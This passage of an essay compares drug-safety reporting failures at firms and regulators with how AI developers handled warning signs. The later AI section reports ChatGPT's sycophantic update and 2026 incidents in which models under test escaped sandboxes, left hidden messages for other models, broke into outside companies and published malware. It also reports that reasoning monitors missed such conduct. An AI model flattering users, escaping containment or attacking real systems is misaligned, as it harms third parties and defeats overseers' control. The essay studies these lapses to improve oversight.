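Changing the contractor doesn't necessarily help. Call-centre contractors for Novo Nordisk rejected reports for lacking an identifiable patient, but FDA inspectors found the identifying details in the original documents. The company noticed the problem and hired a different call centre in October 2023, but staff continued to reject valid cases. Another report, of suicidal thoughts in a person taking semaglutide, reached the company on 9 December 2024 and waited for a medical review until the inspectors pointed it out. The FDA received it on 5 February 2025, 58 days after the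 company did, when the limit was 15 days. Bloomberg Law's *Novo Warned on Lax Reporting of Ozempic Side Effects, Deaths* (2026) notes that the agency did not say whether the company's drugs had caused any of the reported deaths or other events.

Novartis Japan had another failure in 2015, a few months after the suspension, this time unrelated to independence from sales. The system that sent reports to the authorities broke down, and 5,475 cases involving marketed medicines and 154 involving trial drugs were reported late. The health ministry mainly criticised the company's response. Managers had expected a quick repair, so they didn't bring in extra staff or send the reports on paper, and they told the regulators only after reports were overdue.

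### How late are the reports that arrive?

In a July 2015 research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic examined more than 1.6 million reports of serious and unexpected events that companies had sent to the FDA between January 2004 and June 2014. About 10 per cent had missed the 15-day limit. According to Psychiatric News' *1 in 10 Serious or Unexpected Adverse Drug Events Not Reported* (2015), roughly half of the late reports arrived within 90 days, and a quarter took more than 180.

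Reports of deaths were late more often than other reports. The counts below come from Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015), and the percentages come from The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*.

| | Late reports | Share on time |
|---|---|---|
| Patient died | 40,464 | 88.3% |
| Patient did not die | 119,919 | 90.7% |

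The odds of a late report were therefore about 1.3 times as high when the patient had died. MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events* says the link remained after the researchers adjusted for the patient's age, sex, weight and number of other prescriptions, who had told the company, and whether the report was electronic or on paper. The table implies about 346,000 reports of deaths in all. If companies had been late with these only as often as with other reports, about 8,300 fewer would have missed the deadline.

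This pattern could mean that companies hold back the most damaging news. The researchers also suggest a more innocent explanation, that companies take longer to verify deaths, although the rules give them no extra time to do so. Andrews (2015), in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*, reports that the researchers see no plausible practical reason for delays of several months, since the FDA does not ask companies to establish the cause or check a report's accuracy before sending it. But the dates don't show whether a company withheld a report deliberately or mislaid it. If a company forgot a backlog with as many deaths as Roche's and eventually filed them all, that backlog alone would add more late reports than the 8,300 that need explaining.

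The study probably underestimates the problem. It could count only reports that eventually arrived, and it relied on dates supplied by the companies. If a sales representative hears of a death in March and the safety department hears of it in June, a company that wrongly counts from June appears to be on time. Companies can also avoid the deadline by classifying an event as not serious. The FDA has complained about both practices in letters to companies.

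### Getting reports to the right people

Novartis told all its employees to forward every adverse event they learned of to the safety department within 24 hours. It trained them not to judge first whether the event was serious or whether the drug had caused it. That makes the job simpler for sales representatives, who lack the expertise to judge either, but it gives the safety department more trivial reports to read. The company also made reporting part of each representative's performance review. This may help when a manager would otherwise care only about sales, though a representative with no reports may have been careless or may have heard of no events.

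After the training and the search of April 2014, the number of cases reaching the safety department rose by about 40 per cent. If the true number of events stayed the same and staff now forwarded all of them, about 29 per cent had previously not reached the department (1 − 1/1.4). Some of the increase may have come from old cases found in the search, and Novartis published the figure too early to show whether the increase lasted.

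Novartis also found that representatives were describing side effects in the free-text boxes of sales software instead of on the proper form. It removed the boxes until it could install a system that would alert a manager to each new entry. The manager would check whether the entry mentioned a side effect and whether the safety department had the report. But without a free-text box, some people may write nothing at all instead of using the right form. The planned check also relied on the sales managers whose supervision had already failed, so Novartis arranged for employees outside sales to inspect the process regularly and for its Swiss head office to audit it.

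Outside inspectors uncovered much of what went wrong at Roche and Novo Nordisk, but they depend on companies being open with them. Roche's qualified person told the High Court that companies tend to accept inspectors' findings without argument, partly in the hope of a milder report. Roche went to court because it believed the British regulator had used a follow-up inspection to gather evidence for the penalty case. It said that if it had known this, it could have taken legal advice and used its right to silence. Roche lost, according to European Biotechnology's *Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine*. Even so, a company that expects an inspection to lead to a large fine has a reason to volunteer less.

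Rita Redberg, the editor of *JAMA Internal Medicine*, wrote in 2015 that companies had faced no disciplinary action for late reports, so little deterred them. Karaca-Mandic doubted that anyone could tell how well tougher penalties would work without knowing what enforcement costs. She preferred to encourage doctors and patients to report directly to the FDA, which would bypass the company's internal routes. Only about 5 per cent of the reports the agency received during the study period came that way.

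Novartis also planned to compare its sales and safety databases regularly, which is known as reconciliation. For the invented joint-pain drug, an analyst might search a year of sales notes for words such as "jaundice", "liver" and "yellow", find 40 relevant entries, and match them to safety reports by date, clinic and the patient's age. If 31 match, someone has to follow up the other nine. This check can work even if the representative didn't recognise a side effect, as long as they wrote something down. At Roche, comparing the insurance programme's list of deaths with the safety database would have exposed the gap years earlier, provided that someone in drug safety knew the list existed.

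## Should the regulator that approved a drug also judge its harms?

At the FDA, the office that approved a drug has also been responsible for deciding whether to act on reports of harm from it. The FDA does not profit from a drug's sales, but a new warning or a withdrawal can make the approval look like a mistake, and the people who recommended approval may be slow to accept that.

The conflict is sharpest when there was a warning sign before approval. Nobody could expect the trials to find a reaction that affects one user in 20,000, so a reviewer can act on it later without embarrassment. The invented joint-pain drug is a harder case because its trials produced two abnormal liver tests, which a company physician blamed on alcohol. If an FDA reviewer accepted that explanation, the first reports of jaundice would cast doubt on the reviewer's judgement as well as the company's.

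But the reviewer also knows how much pain the drug relieves, which patients have no alternative, and what the trials measured. Someone who sees only the reports of harm might withdraw a drug that does more good than harm.

### The FDA's two offices

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described in *Drug Safety* (2006) how the FDA divided this work between two offices. The Office of New Drugs approved medicines and decided what to do if they later proved harmful. The Office of Drug Safety studied harms after medicines went on sale and advised the Office of New Drugs.

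| | Office of New Drugs | Office of Drug Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in 2005 | 715 | 106 |
| Spending in 2005 | $110.6 million | $26.9 million |
| Part paid from drug company fees | $57.2 million | $7.6 million |
| Evidence it mainly used for marketed drugs | Clinical trials | Reports of suspected reactions and studies of patients in ordinary care |
| Power over marketed drugs | Decided | Advised |

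The FDA estimated that staff in its approval office spent 51 per cent of their time on safety, before and after approval. The office also largely determined what the safety staff worked on. In 2004 the safety office's main surveillance division wrote about 600 formal opinions. The approval office had requested 71 per cent of them. The division had started only 7 per cent on its own initiative, and that share was falling.

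Safety staff told GAO that some of the opinions they sent to the approval office fell into a "black hole", because the office answered late or not at all. The approval office's director conceded that its staff probably did not always explain why they had rejected a recommendation. The safety office did not keep track of its staff's recommendations, so it could not follow up on them systematically or give GAO a summary of the safety measures they had recommended in 2004. It had also had eight directors in ten years, four of whom were only acting directors.

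### David Graham and the Vioxx study

The arrangement became a public controversy on 18 November 2004, seven weeks after Merck withdrew Vioxx. David Graham, the safety office's associate director for science and medicine, told the Senate Finance Committee that the arrangement created an "inherent conflict of interest". He also said that the division that had approved a drug was often the greatest obstacle to protecting the public from that drug (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, 2004).

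Graham had worked with Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health care organisation, to compare users of Vioxx with users of Celebrex, a similar painkiller. He found that the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death was 3.7 times as high on high-dose Vioxx and 1.5 times as high on the low dose. In August 2004 he prepared to present the results at a conference in France and to conclude that doctors should not prescribe the high dose.

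According to Graham, managers threatened to stop him from presenting unless he changed this conclusion. The director of the approval office suggested in an email that he change it because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose. Graham's own managers in the safety office also pressured him, and one of them called the study "a scientific rumor" on 22 September, eight days before Vioxx came off the market.

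Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the approval office, gave the FDA's reply at the same hearing (*Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*, 2004). She said that scientists in both offices had raised questions about the study's design and statistics, which the conference poster did not set out in detail. They also doubted that the evidence supported never using the high dose, since the label already advised against long-term use. She said Graham revised his conclusions voluntarily and presented the poster with a note that some of its views were not necessarily the FDA's.

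According to both accounts, managers challenged the conclusion before Graham could present it. Scientific criticism of an unpublished study is normal, and the objection to the word "never" may have been fair. But if Graham described the email accurately, the objection in it was that his finding did not fit the agency's plans, which is no reason to think the finding wrong. In defending the FDA, Kweder incorrectly said that all the trials of long-term Vioxx use had data safety monitoring committees, but the Alzheimer's prevention trial had none.

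The dispute continued after the hearing. California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job* relays a Washington Post report that FDA managers had anonymously called a whistleblower protection group to try to discredit Graham.

Graham also objected to the standard of proof. Before approving a drug, the FDA usually wanted 95 per cent confidence that it worked, which protects patients from useless medicines. He said the approval office then wanted the same confidence that a marketed drug was harmful, which makes it harder to act against the drug. Suppose a study finds 40 per cent more heart attacks among a drug's users, with a confidence interval from 5 per cent fewer to 106 per cent more. The result fails the usual test, but it is compatible with a doubling of the risk.

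He compared the FDA's approach to calling a gun unloaded when 90 of its 100 chambers held bullets. This overstates the case. The 95 per cent threshold concerns how surprising the data would be if the drug did no harm, so a result that narrowly misses it does not mean that the drug has a 90 per cent chance of being harmful. But he was right that the rule leaves patients to bear the risk while the evidence is in doubt.

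### Four disputes over marketed drugs

GAO's case studies include similar disagreements. In March 2004 safety staff recommended a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, for the painkiller Bextra. They had found that its risk of serious skin reactions was 8 to 13 times that of similar drugs. The approval office disagreed and asked for another analysis, but accepted the recommendation about five months later. In 2005 the FDA asked the manufacturer to withdraw Bextra, partly because of these reactions.

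The approval office could also decide what the FDA's outside advisers heard. In early 2004 a safety epidemiologist concluded from trial data that antidepressants were linked to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children. The approval office suspected that companies had classified the events inconsistently and asked outside experts to review every case. The review would take months, and the epidemiologist thought the evidence was already good enough to discourage the use of all but one of the drugs in depressed children in the meantime. The approval office did not let him present his analysis to the advisers in February. Its director and the head of the FDA's drug centre later told GAO that this had been a mistake. In October, after the review, the FDA told manufacturers to add a boxed warning.

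It is less clear who was right about Arava, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. In 2002 safety staff recommended withdrawing it because of liver failure. The approval office replied that some of the cases did not meet the definition of acute liver failure and that others probably had different causes. GAO did not judge the science, and Arava stayed on the market. In March 2003 the approval office presented its own analysis to the advisers and excluded the safety staff's, so the advisers could not compare the two.

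The disagreements were not always between the two offices. In 1997 people in both wanted stronger action against Propulsid, the American brand of cisapride, because of its heart risks, but the FDA chose to change the label again. Researchers later found that a 1998 warning had not significantly reduced the share of users who should not have been taking the drug. On Vioxx, the safety office itself concluded in 2001 that reports of suspected reactions could not establish a link with heart disease, which is common among older people with arthritis.

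GAO found that the FDA had no agreed criteria for which safety measures to take and when, so decisions often depended on the judgement of whoever reviewed the data. GAO thought such criteria might have settled some disagreements sooner. GAO's four cases were chosen because they involved serious safety problems, so they cannot show how often the approval office was wrong. Staff in both offices said the two offices usually agreed.

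### Why the FDA did not get a separate safety centre

Some legislators, consumer groups and researchers wanted Congress to move responsibility for drug safety from the people who approved drugs to an independent centre inside the FDA or even a new agency. Kweder told the 2004 hearing that an independent safety office was worth considering, according to Pink Sheet's *“Independent” Drug Safety Office Is Goal Of Senate Vioxx Investigation*.

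The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, to review the whole system. Its committee reported in 2006, and the chapter on the agency's culture, *A Culture of Safety* (Institute of Medicine, 2007), confirmed much of the criticism. The approval office's physicians were trained on randomised trials and often considered other evidence "soft", while the safety office's epidemiologists worked mostly with that other evidence and gave it great weight. When the committee asked managers about the tension, some called it a squabble that did not need their attention.

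The committee still advised against a separate centre. It argued that a regulator has to judge benefits and harms together. It also argued that approval staff gain knowledge over years of reviewing a drug's trials, and that this knowledge would be lost if a different organisation took over after launch. Two organisations working in isolation might each have only half the information they needed. Critics had described the safety staff as too averse to risk because they saw little evidence of how drugs helped patients.

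Instead, the committee recommended that a member of the safety office join the review team for every new drug, and that the safety and approval offices share authority over safety measures after approval. The safety staff would learn about a drug's benefits before launch, and the approval staff could no longer treat them as occasional consultants. The approval office would still decide whether to approve the drug.

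The recommendation for joint authority doesn't specify what happens when the two offices disagree. If both must consent to a warning, the approval office can still block it. If either can order one, the safety office can act alone, and it could be wrong about a drug like Arava. Disagreements could also go to a senior official who had no part in the approval. The committee wrote that if its recommendations failed to restore public trust, the government might have no alternative to major structural change.

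The FDA had already made some changes. In 2005 it created a Drug Safety Oversight Board, on which the approval and safety offices each had three of the drug centre's 11 votes. Members who had worked on a drug's approval or safety review could not vote on that drug, but the board met in private and did not track every recommendation. The Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007) records that in May 2006 the FDA renamed the safety office the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology and gave it the same rank as the approval office. The higher rank did not give the safety office decision-making power. The FDA's response on joint authority was also cautious. According to the National Academies, it planned to study whether safety staff could join reviews earlier.

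### What Congress changed in 2007

According to a later report to Congress by HHS, the US health department, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of September 2007 gave the FDA new powers over drug safety and authorised more funding for that work. Before the Act, the FDA could withdraw a drug's approval but had to negotiate most lesser measures, including label changes. It also had little leverage over companies that did not finish the post-approval studies they had promised. GAO cited an estimate that the completion rate for promised studies was 24 per cent between 1991 and 2003.

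The Act let the FDA order new studies when a safety concern arose, require label changes and impose conditions on how a risky drug is supplied. It also required the FDA to consult both offices when deciding whether a drug needed such conditions. But Congress did not create a separate safety centre or let the safety office act over the approval office's objection. The reform therefore strengthened the FDA against companies more than it strengthened the safety office within the FDA.

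The power to order studies helps with some internal disputes. An approval office that doubts a signal can now order a study, where previously it might have had to ask the company to do one voluntarily. But the office first has to accept that the doubt is worth a study.

### Review deadlines

Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees to fund faster reviews. In return, the agency accepted targets, such as completing 90 per cent of standard reviews within 12 months, a limit later reduced to ten months. Until 2002 it could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on the market. After that it could use about 5 per cent of them for monitoring, but only of recently approved drugs. The Institute of Medicine worried that the agency would put reviews ahead of monitoring because only reviews had deadlines. It also cited a 2003 government survey in which 18 per cent of 401 FDA reviewers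 said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs approved in the two months before a review deadline with similar drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8), and the odds of a later boxed warning were 4.4 times as high (1.2 to 20.5). The intervals are very wide because withdrawals and boxed warnings are rare.

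FDA staff disputed the data in the same journal. The researchers made corrections but defended their conclusion. In a 2012 analysis, Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before deadlines to more safety problems. Neither study was an experiment. Reviewers may take until the deadline because a drug is hard to judge, and such a drug might have caused problems no matter when they approved it.

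Earlier research on whether faster reviews in general led to more withdrawals was inconclusive. The Institute of Medicine cites a review of 20 withdrawals that found no trend. It also cites GAO figures in which the share of drugs withdrawn rose from 1.56 per cent in 1993–1996 to 5.34 per cent in 1997–2000. But only 15 drugs were withdrawn from 1985 to 2000, so a few cases could produce an increase of that size.

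If the link with deadlines is real, it makes the conflict worse. An official who approved a drug in a hurry has more reason to fear a second review of it, and the next deadline leaves less time to do that review.

### Europe's advisory committee

The EU separated the two judgements further in 2012, when the European Medicines Agency's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee began work. It has its own members and works alongside the committee that assesses applications for approval. When it reviews the safety of a drug with a single European approval, its recommendation normally goes to the approvals committee, which gives the agency's opinion. The European Commission then makes the legal decision. The safety committee only advises, like the FDA's safety office, but EU law requires the approvals committee to give a detailed scientific explanation if it departs from the safety committee's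 recommendation.

The two committees disagreed in 2014 over the osteoporosis drug Protelos. In January the safety committee recommended suspending it because of heart risks. In February the approvals committee decided to keep it for patients who could not take other treatments, with regular heart checks. Either view is defensible, since a suspension would have left some patients untreated. The agency announced both positions, so doctors, unlike the FDA's advisers on Arava, could learn of the disagreement and the reasons for it.

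The rule stops the approvals committee from ignoring a recommendation without comment, but the explanation does not guarantee a better decision. National authorities nominate most members of both committees, and some of those authorities approved older drugs that the safety committee now reviews.

### Mediator in France

Protelos came from the French company Servier, whose diabetes drug Mediator (benfluorex) led to one of Europe's worst drug scandals. Mediator went on sale in 1976, and many doctors prescribed it for weight loss. It belongs to the fenfluramines, a family of appetite suppressants that can damage heart valves and cause dangerously high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. The main drugs in that family left the world market in 1997, but Mediator stayed on sale in France until November 2009. By then Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, had gathered evidence of valve damage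 among its users. Estimates of the deaths it caused range from about 500 to 2,000.

The French regulator had reasons to act much earlier. In 1995 the authorities barred pharmacists from preparing benfluorex and other appetite suppressants themselves, but left Servier's benfluorex tablets, Mediator, on sale. In 2016 France's highest administrative court held the state liable for failing to suspend Mediator from July 1999. A criminal court in Paris fined the regulator €303,000 in 2021 for having "seriously failed in its health policing mission", according to pharmaphorum's *Servier facing €431m penalties in new Mediator judgment*.

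The same court convicted Servier of aggravated deception, manslaughter and causing injury, but acquitted it of fraud. It found that the company had enough evidence from 1995 onwards to recognise the deadly risk, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Mediator les laboratoires Servier font appel de leur condamnation*. Prosecutors, Servier and some of the victims appealed.

On 20 December 2023 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2023) upheld the convictions and added a conviction for fraud. It ruled that Servier had knowingly hidden Mediator's appetite-suppressing effect and had used deception to obtain the drug's original approval in 1974 and its renewals up to 2007. The court fined six Servier companies about €9.2 million in total and ordered them to repay €415.6 million to health insurers. Jean-Philippe Seta, the group's former operational head, received a four-year sentence, with three years suspended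 and one to be served at home with an electronic tag. Servier planned to appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court. Servier says that by 31 July 2026 it had offered 4,549 patients €293.4 million in compensation and paid €261.6 million of it.

The court found that the regulator had failed but had also been deceived. Servier would have given a separate safety office the same misleading account of the drug. But the regulator could have compared Mediator with its chemical relatives without the company's help, and the 1995 ban suggests that officials had noticed the resemblance. They could have reconsidered their earlier decision at each renewal, but they let it stand.

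The regulator's closeness to Servier may also have played a part. *Mediator° trial appeal*, from the French medical journal Prescrire, refers to the journal's earlier article on the "cosy relationship" between the regulator's representatives and the company. Dividing a regulator into two offices does little about this if the company has close ties to both.

### Staffing and reporting at the FDA since 2025

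In March 2025 the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said drug reviewers and inspectors would be spared, but did not say whether the exemption also covered the epidemiologists and pharmacists who study harms after drugs go on sale. An office that can only persuade depends heavily on experienced staff, because a weak analysis is easy to dismiss. It also needs time for enquiries that nobody has asked it to make.

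In August 2025 the FDA began publishing reports of suspected drug reactions daily instead of quarterly. Outside researchers can now notice an unusual cluster of reports without waiting for the FDA to mention it. But the reports still have the same gaps and duplicates, and outsiders cannot order a company to run a study.

### What a safety office can do if it only advises

An advisory office gives the regulator a second opinion from people who did not recommend the approval. The advisory office was right about Bextra months before the approval office accepted its recommendation. Without a separate office, there might have been no such recommendation. GAO later used the written analyses to reconstruct the delay.

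Having a separate safety office was not enough to make anyone act on its advice, and it did not fully protect the staff who gave that advice. Graham's managers had not approved Vioxx, but he says they too pressed him to change his conclusions. They worked in an agency whose leaders had already taken a position on the drug. A separate office is of limited use if its managers see their job as keeping the approval office happy.

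The FDA's record also bears on whether a company should separate safety staff from developers. The approval office had no sales to protect, but it still resisted some findings that cast doubt on its earlier decisions. This suggests that attachment to a past judgement can delay action even without a profit motive. The FDA is an imperfect test, however, because it was also under pressure from deadlines and fees.

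Giving the safety office full control would remove the approval office's veto, but decisions would then draw less on the approval staff's knowledge of a drug's benefits. A less drastic reform would let the safety office choose its own investigations, publish its advice and require the approval office to explain its response in writing by a fixed date. If the offices still disagreed, someone who had not approved the drug would decide. The EU already requires the written explanation. Approval staff could still argue that a drug like Arava should stay on sale, but they could not keep the opposing analysis from the people advising on the decision.

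## How have AI developers handled warning signs before and after release?

AI developers have a much shorter record than drug companies, but they too have released a product despite staff doubts, and warnings have not always reached the people who could act on them. The best-documented cases are an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, flatter its users, and several incidents in 2026 in which models under test broke into outside organisations' computers. In each case it matters who saw the warning sign, who interpreted it, who could act on it and what the company disclosed.

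Most of the evidence here comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which chose what to publish about their own mistakes. Unlike the court exhibits on Merck and Bayer, it may therefore make the companies look better than they should.

### The GPT-4o update

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI updated the model behind it, GPT-4o, every few months. The update that reached users on 25 April made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people even when this was bad for them. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

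The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its chat models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more of the kind that score well. The April update added scores based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

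Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally gave good results. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of them explicitly flagged, although colleagues had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of people using the old one. Users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

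OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update because of the users' reactions, and a week later described this as "the wrong call". The testers' unease was not formal grounds for blocking a launch. Safety test results were, but those tests mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

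OpenAI reversed the update quickly. It finished the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday staff could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. That night they changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the worst effects. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's disclosure was poor before it withdrew the update but good afterwards. It had not announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and its release notes contained too little about the changes. After the withdrawal it published a short statement and then, on 2 May, the longer account. It promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy and list known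 limitations when it announces an update. It did not say who would have the final word if testers and product managers disagreed.

### Why the users' approval was weak evidence

The A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If a model has learned to flatter people because they reward flattery, a test that counts those rewards will favour the flattering version, however many users take part. The test therefore repeated the error in the training instead of providing an independent check. A drug company would make a similar mistake if it judged the safety of a habit-forming sedative by asking patients whether they wanted more.

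The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and described a sharper internal disagreement than OpenAI did. According to its reporting, summarised in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about the model and was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. OpenAI mentions only that some testers felt the behaviour was off. Both accounts could be accurate if they describe different people or different stages of the decision.

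This looks like launch pressure, since returning users are worth money to OpenAI, but staff could also have relied in good faith on users' approval, which is the most natural evidence that a product helps people. OpenAI describes the hands-on testers who noticed the problem before launch as experienced model designers, so in this case developers had the better instinct, but OpenAI gave more weight to the user figures. A safety team independent of development might have had more power to stop the launch, but it would not necessarily have noticed the problem sooner.

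### Reports of delusions, and the lawsuits

Some warnings came before the April update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Some believed that it was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. The April update cannot explain emails that arrived a month earlier, so withdrawing it could not have solved the whole problem.

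A drug company would have to treat such an email as a spontaneous report, whoever received it. At OpenAI, these emails went to the chief executive's inbox, and the Times concluded that the company did not see how often disturbing conversations occurred.

The newspaper found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, The Decoder reports. Nine went to hospital and three died, including Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life. Like spontaneous reports, these cases cannot show how common the harm is or how much of it the chatbot caused. People who are already becoming ill may talk to it more.

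Raine's parents sued OpenAI in 2025, and other families and users have brought similar suits. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide or delusions and that OpenAI released it without adequate safeguards. OpenAI denies liability for Raine's death. If the cases go to trial, the exhibits may show what happened to warnings like the March emails, as court documents did for Vioxx and Baycol.

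### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 happened during testing, with models that their developer had not yet released or never meant to release. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. The models got out of their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

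People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem weeks before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed a model leaving messages where other models could read them, and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to models using this improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the test could continue.

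On 4 July the models' activity brought down an internal service, and the next day the security team opened a formal incident. The team removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed. The rebuild incidentally wiped the message board, but the people leading the response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. By 8 July the models had created a new board, and within a few days they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

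Some OpenAI staff had much of the necessary information in May and June, but the people with the power to stop the tests in July did not, so giving them more independence would have made little difference. Similarly, in Roche's insurance programme, one part of the company recorded deaths that the drug safety staff never saw.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July. The next day its investigators connected the two events, and on 21 July the company announced that its models were responsible. In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is accurate for OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion three days before OpenAI's alarm.

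The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, another company, used several other people's accounts, and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used this software on much of its training and on most of its staff's coding assistants, but not on these tests. The company has since found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what these models had done.

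OpenAI's new rules set out when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the usual default in drug safety, where a medicine suspected of causing harm stays on sale until someone proves that it is harmful. OpenAI can use the stricter default because pausing a test takes time and money but doesn't deprive patients of treatment.

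The company also paused one stage of training for its newest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold at the end of August. Altman said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### What Anthropic found in its records

Anthropic learned of its own incidents by searching old records. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. It stopped all its hacking tests that day and identified three incidents the next day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left the tests connected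 to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access.

In one incident, Claude mistook a real company for the fictional target of the exercise, took passwords and got into a database of several hundred records. In another, it published malicious software, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour. It then used what it gained from one of them to enter a security company's systems. In the third, it broke into a company's application and stopped once it recognised that the target was real. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

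The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Someone who read the records of 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. Spot checks are therefore a poor way to find rare misconduct, even when it is serious.

Anthropic's full search in July missed a fourth break-in, from January, which the company disclosed in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and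 no others of similar or greater severity. The result is reassuring, though it depends partly on an Anthropic model's judgement of other Anthropic models.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values, because the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they met was part of the exercise. By September it had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious software, still attacked when there were clearer signs that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the signs were unmistakable. Anthropic now thinks that the models tended to dismiss such signs and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. It regrets using what Claude said to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

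Anthropic had presented the model that stopped by itself as a reason for cautious optimism, but in most of the later reruns the same model continued the attack. Like some of the first interpretations at Merck and GSK, Anthropic's had favored its own product. The company publicly corrected it within weeks, based on work by its own staff.

Anthropic had seen no sign of misconduct this serious in its tests before release. The company has since built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and two newer models about 30 per cent. One of its new monitoring systems would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it relied on the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. A safety physician can make the same mistake by relying on the trial team's explanation of a bad liver test.

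### Other developers and outside testers

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a further case on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty setting doesn't explain its actions.

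Meta also disclosed, in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, that its models had hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) names Google among the companies whose models got out of their test environments over the summer. Because these incidents affected four leading developers within months, one company's carelessness does not fully explain them. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the models were taking hacking tests without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

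### Failures in testing and failures after release

Only the ChatGPT cases closely match what drug safety staff do, because they concern harm to the users of a product on the market.

| | GPT-4o update | Users' mental health crises | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the harm happen? | After release | After release | During testing | During testing |
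| Who saw the sign? | Some expert testers, then users | Users who wrote to OpenAI's leaders, later reporters | An internal team, on-call staff, then Hugging Face | Nobody at the time; Anthropic's staff up to seven months later |
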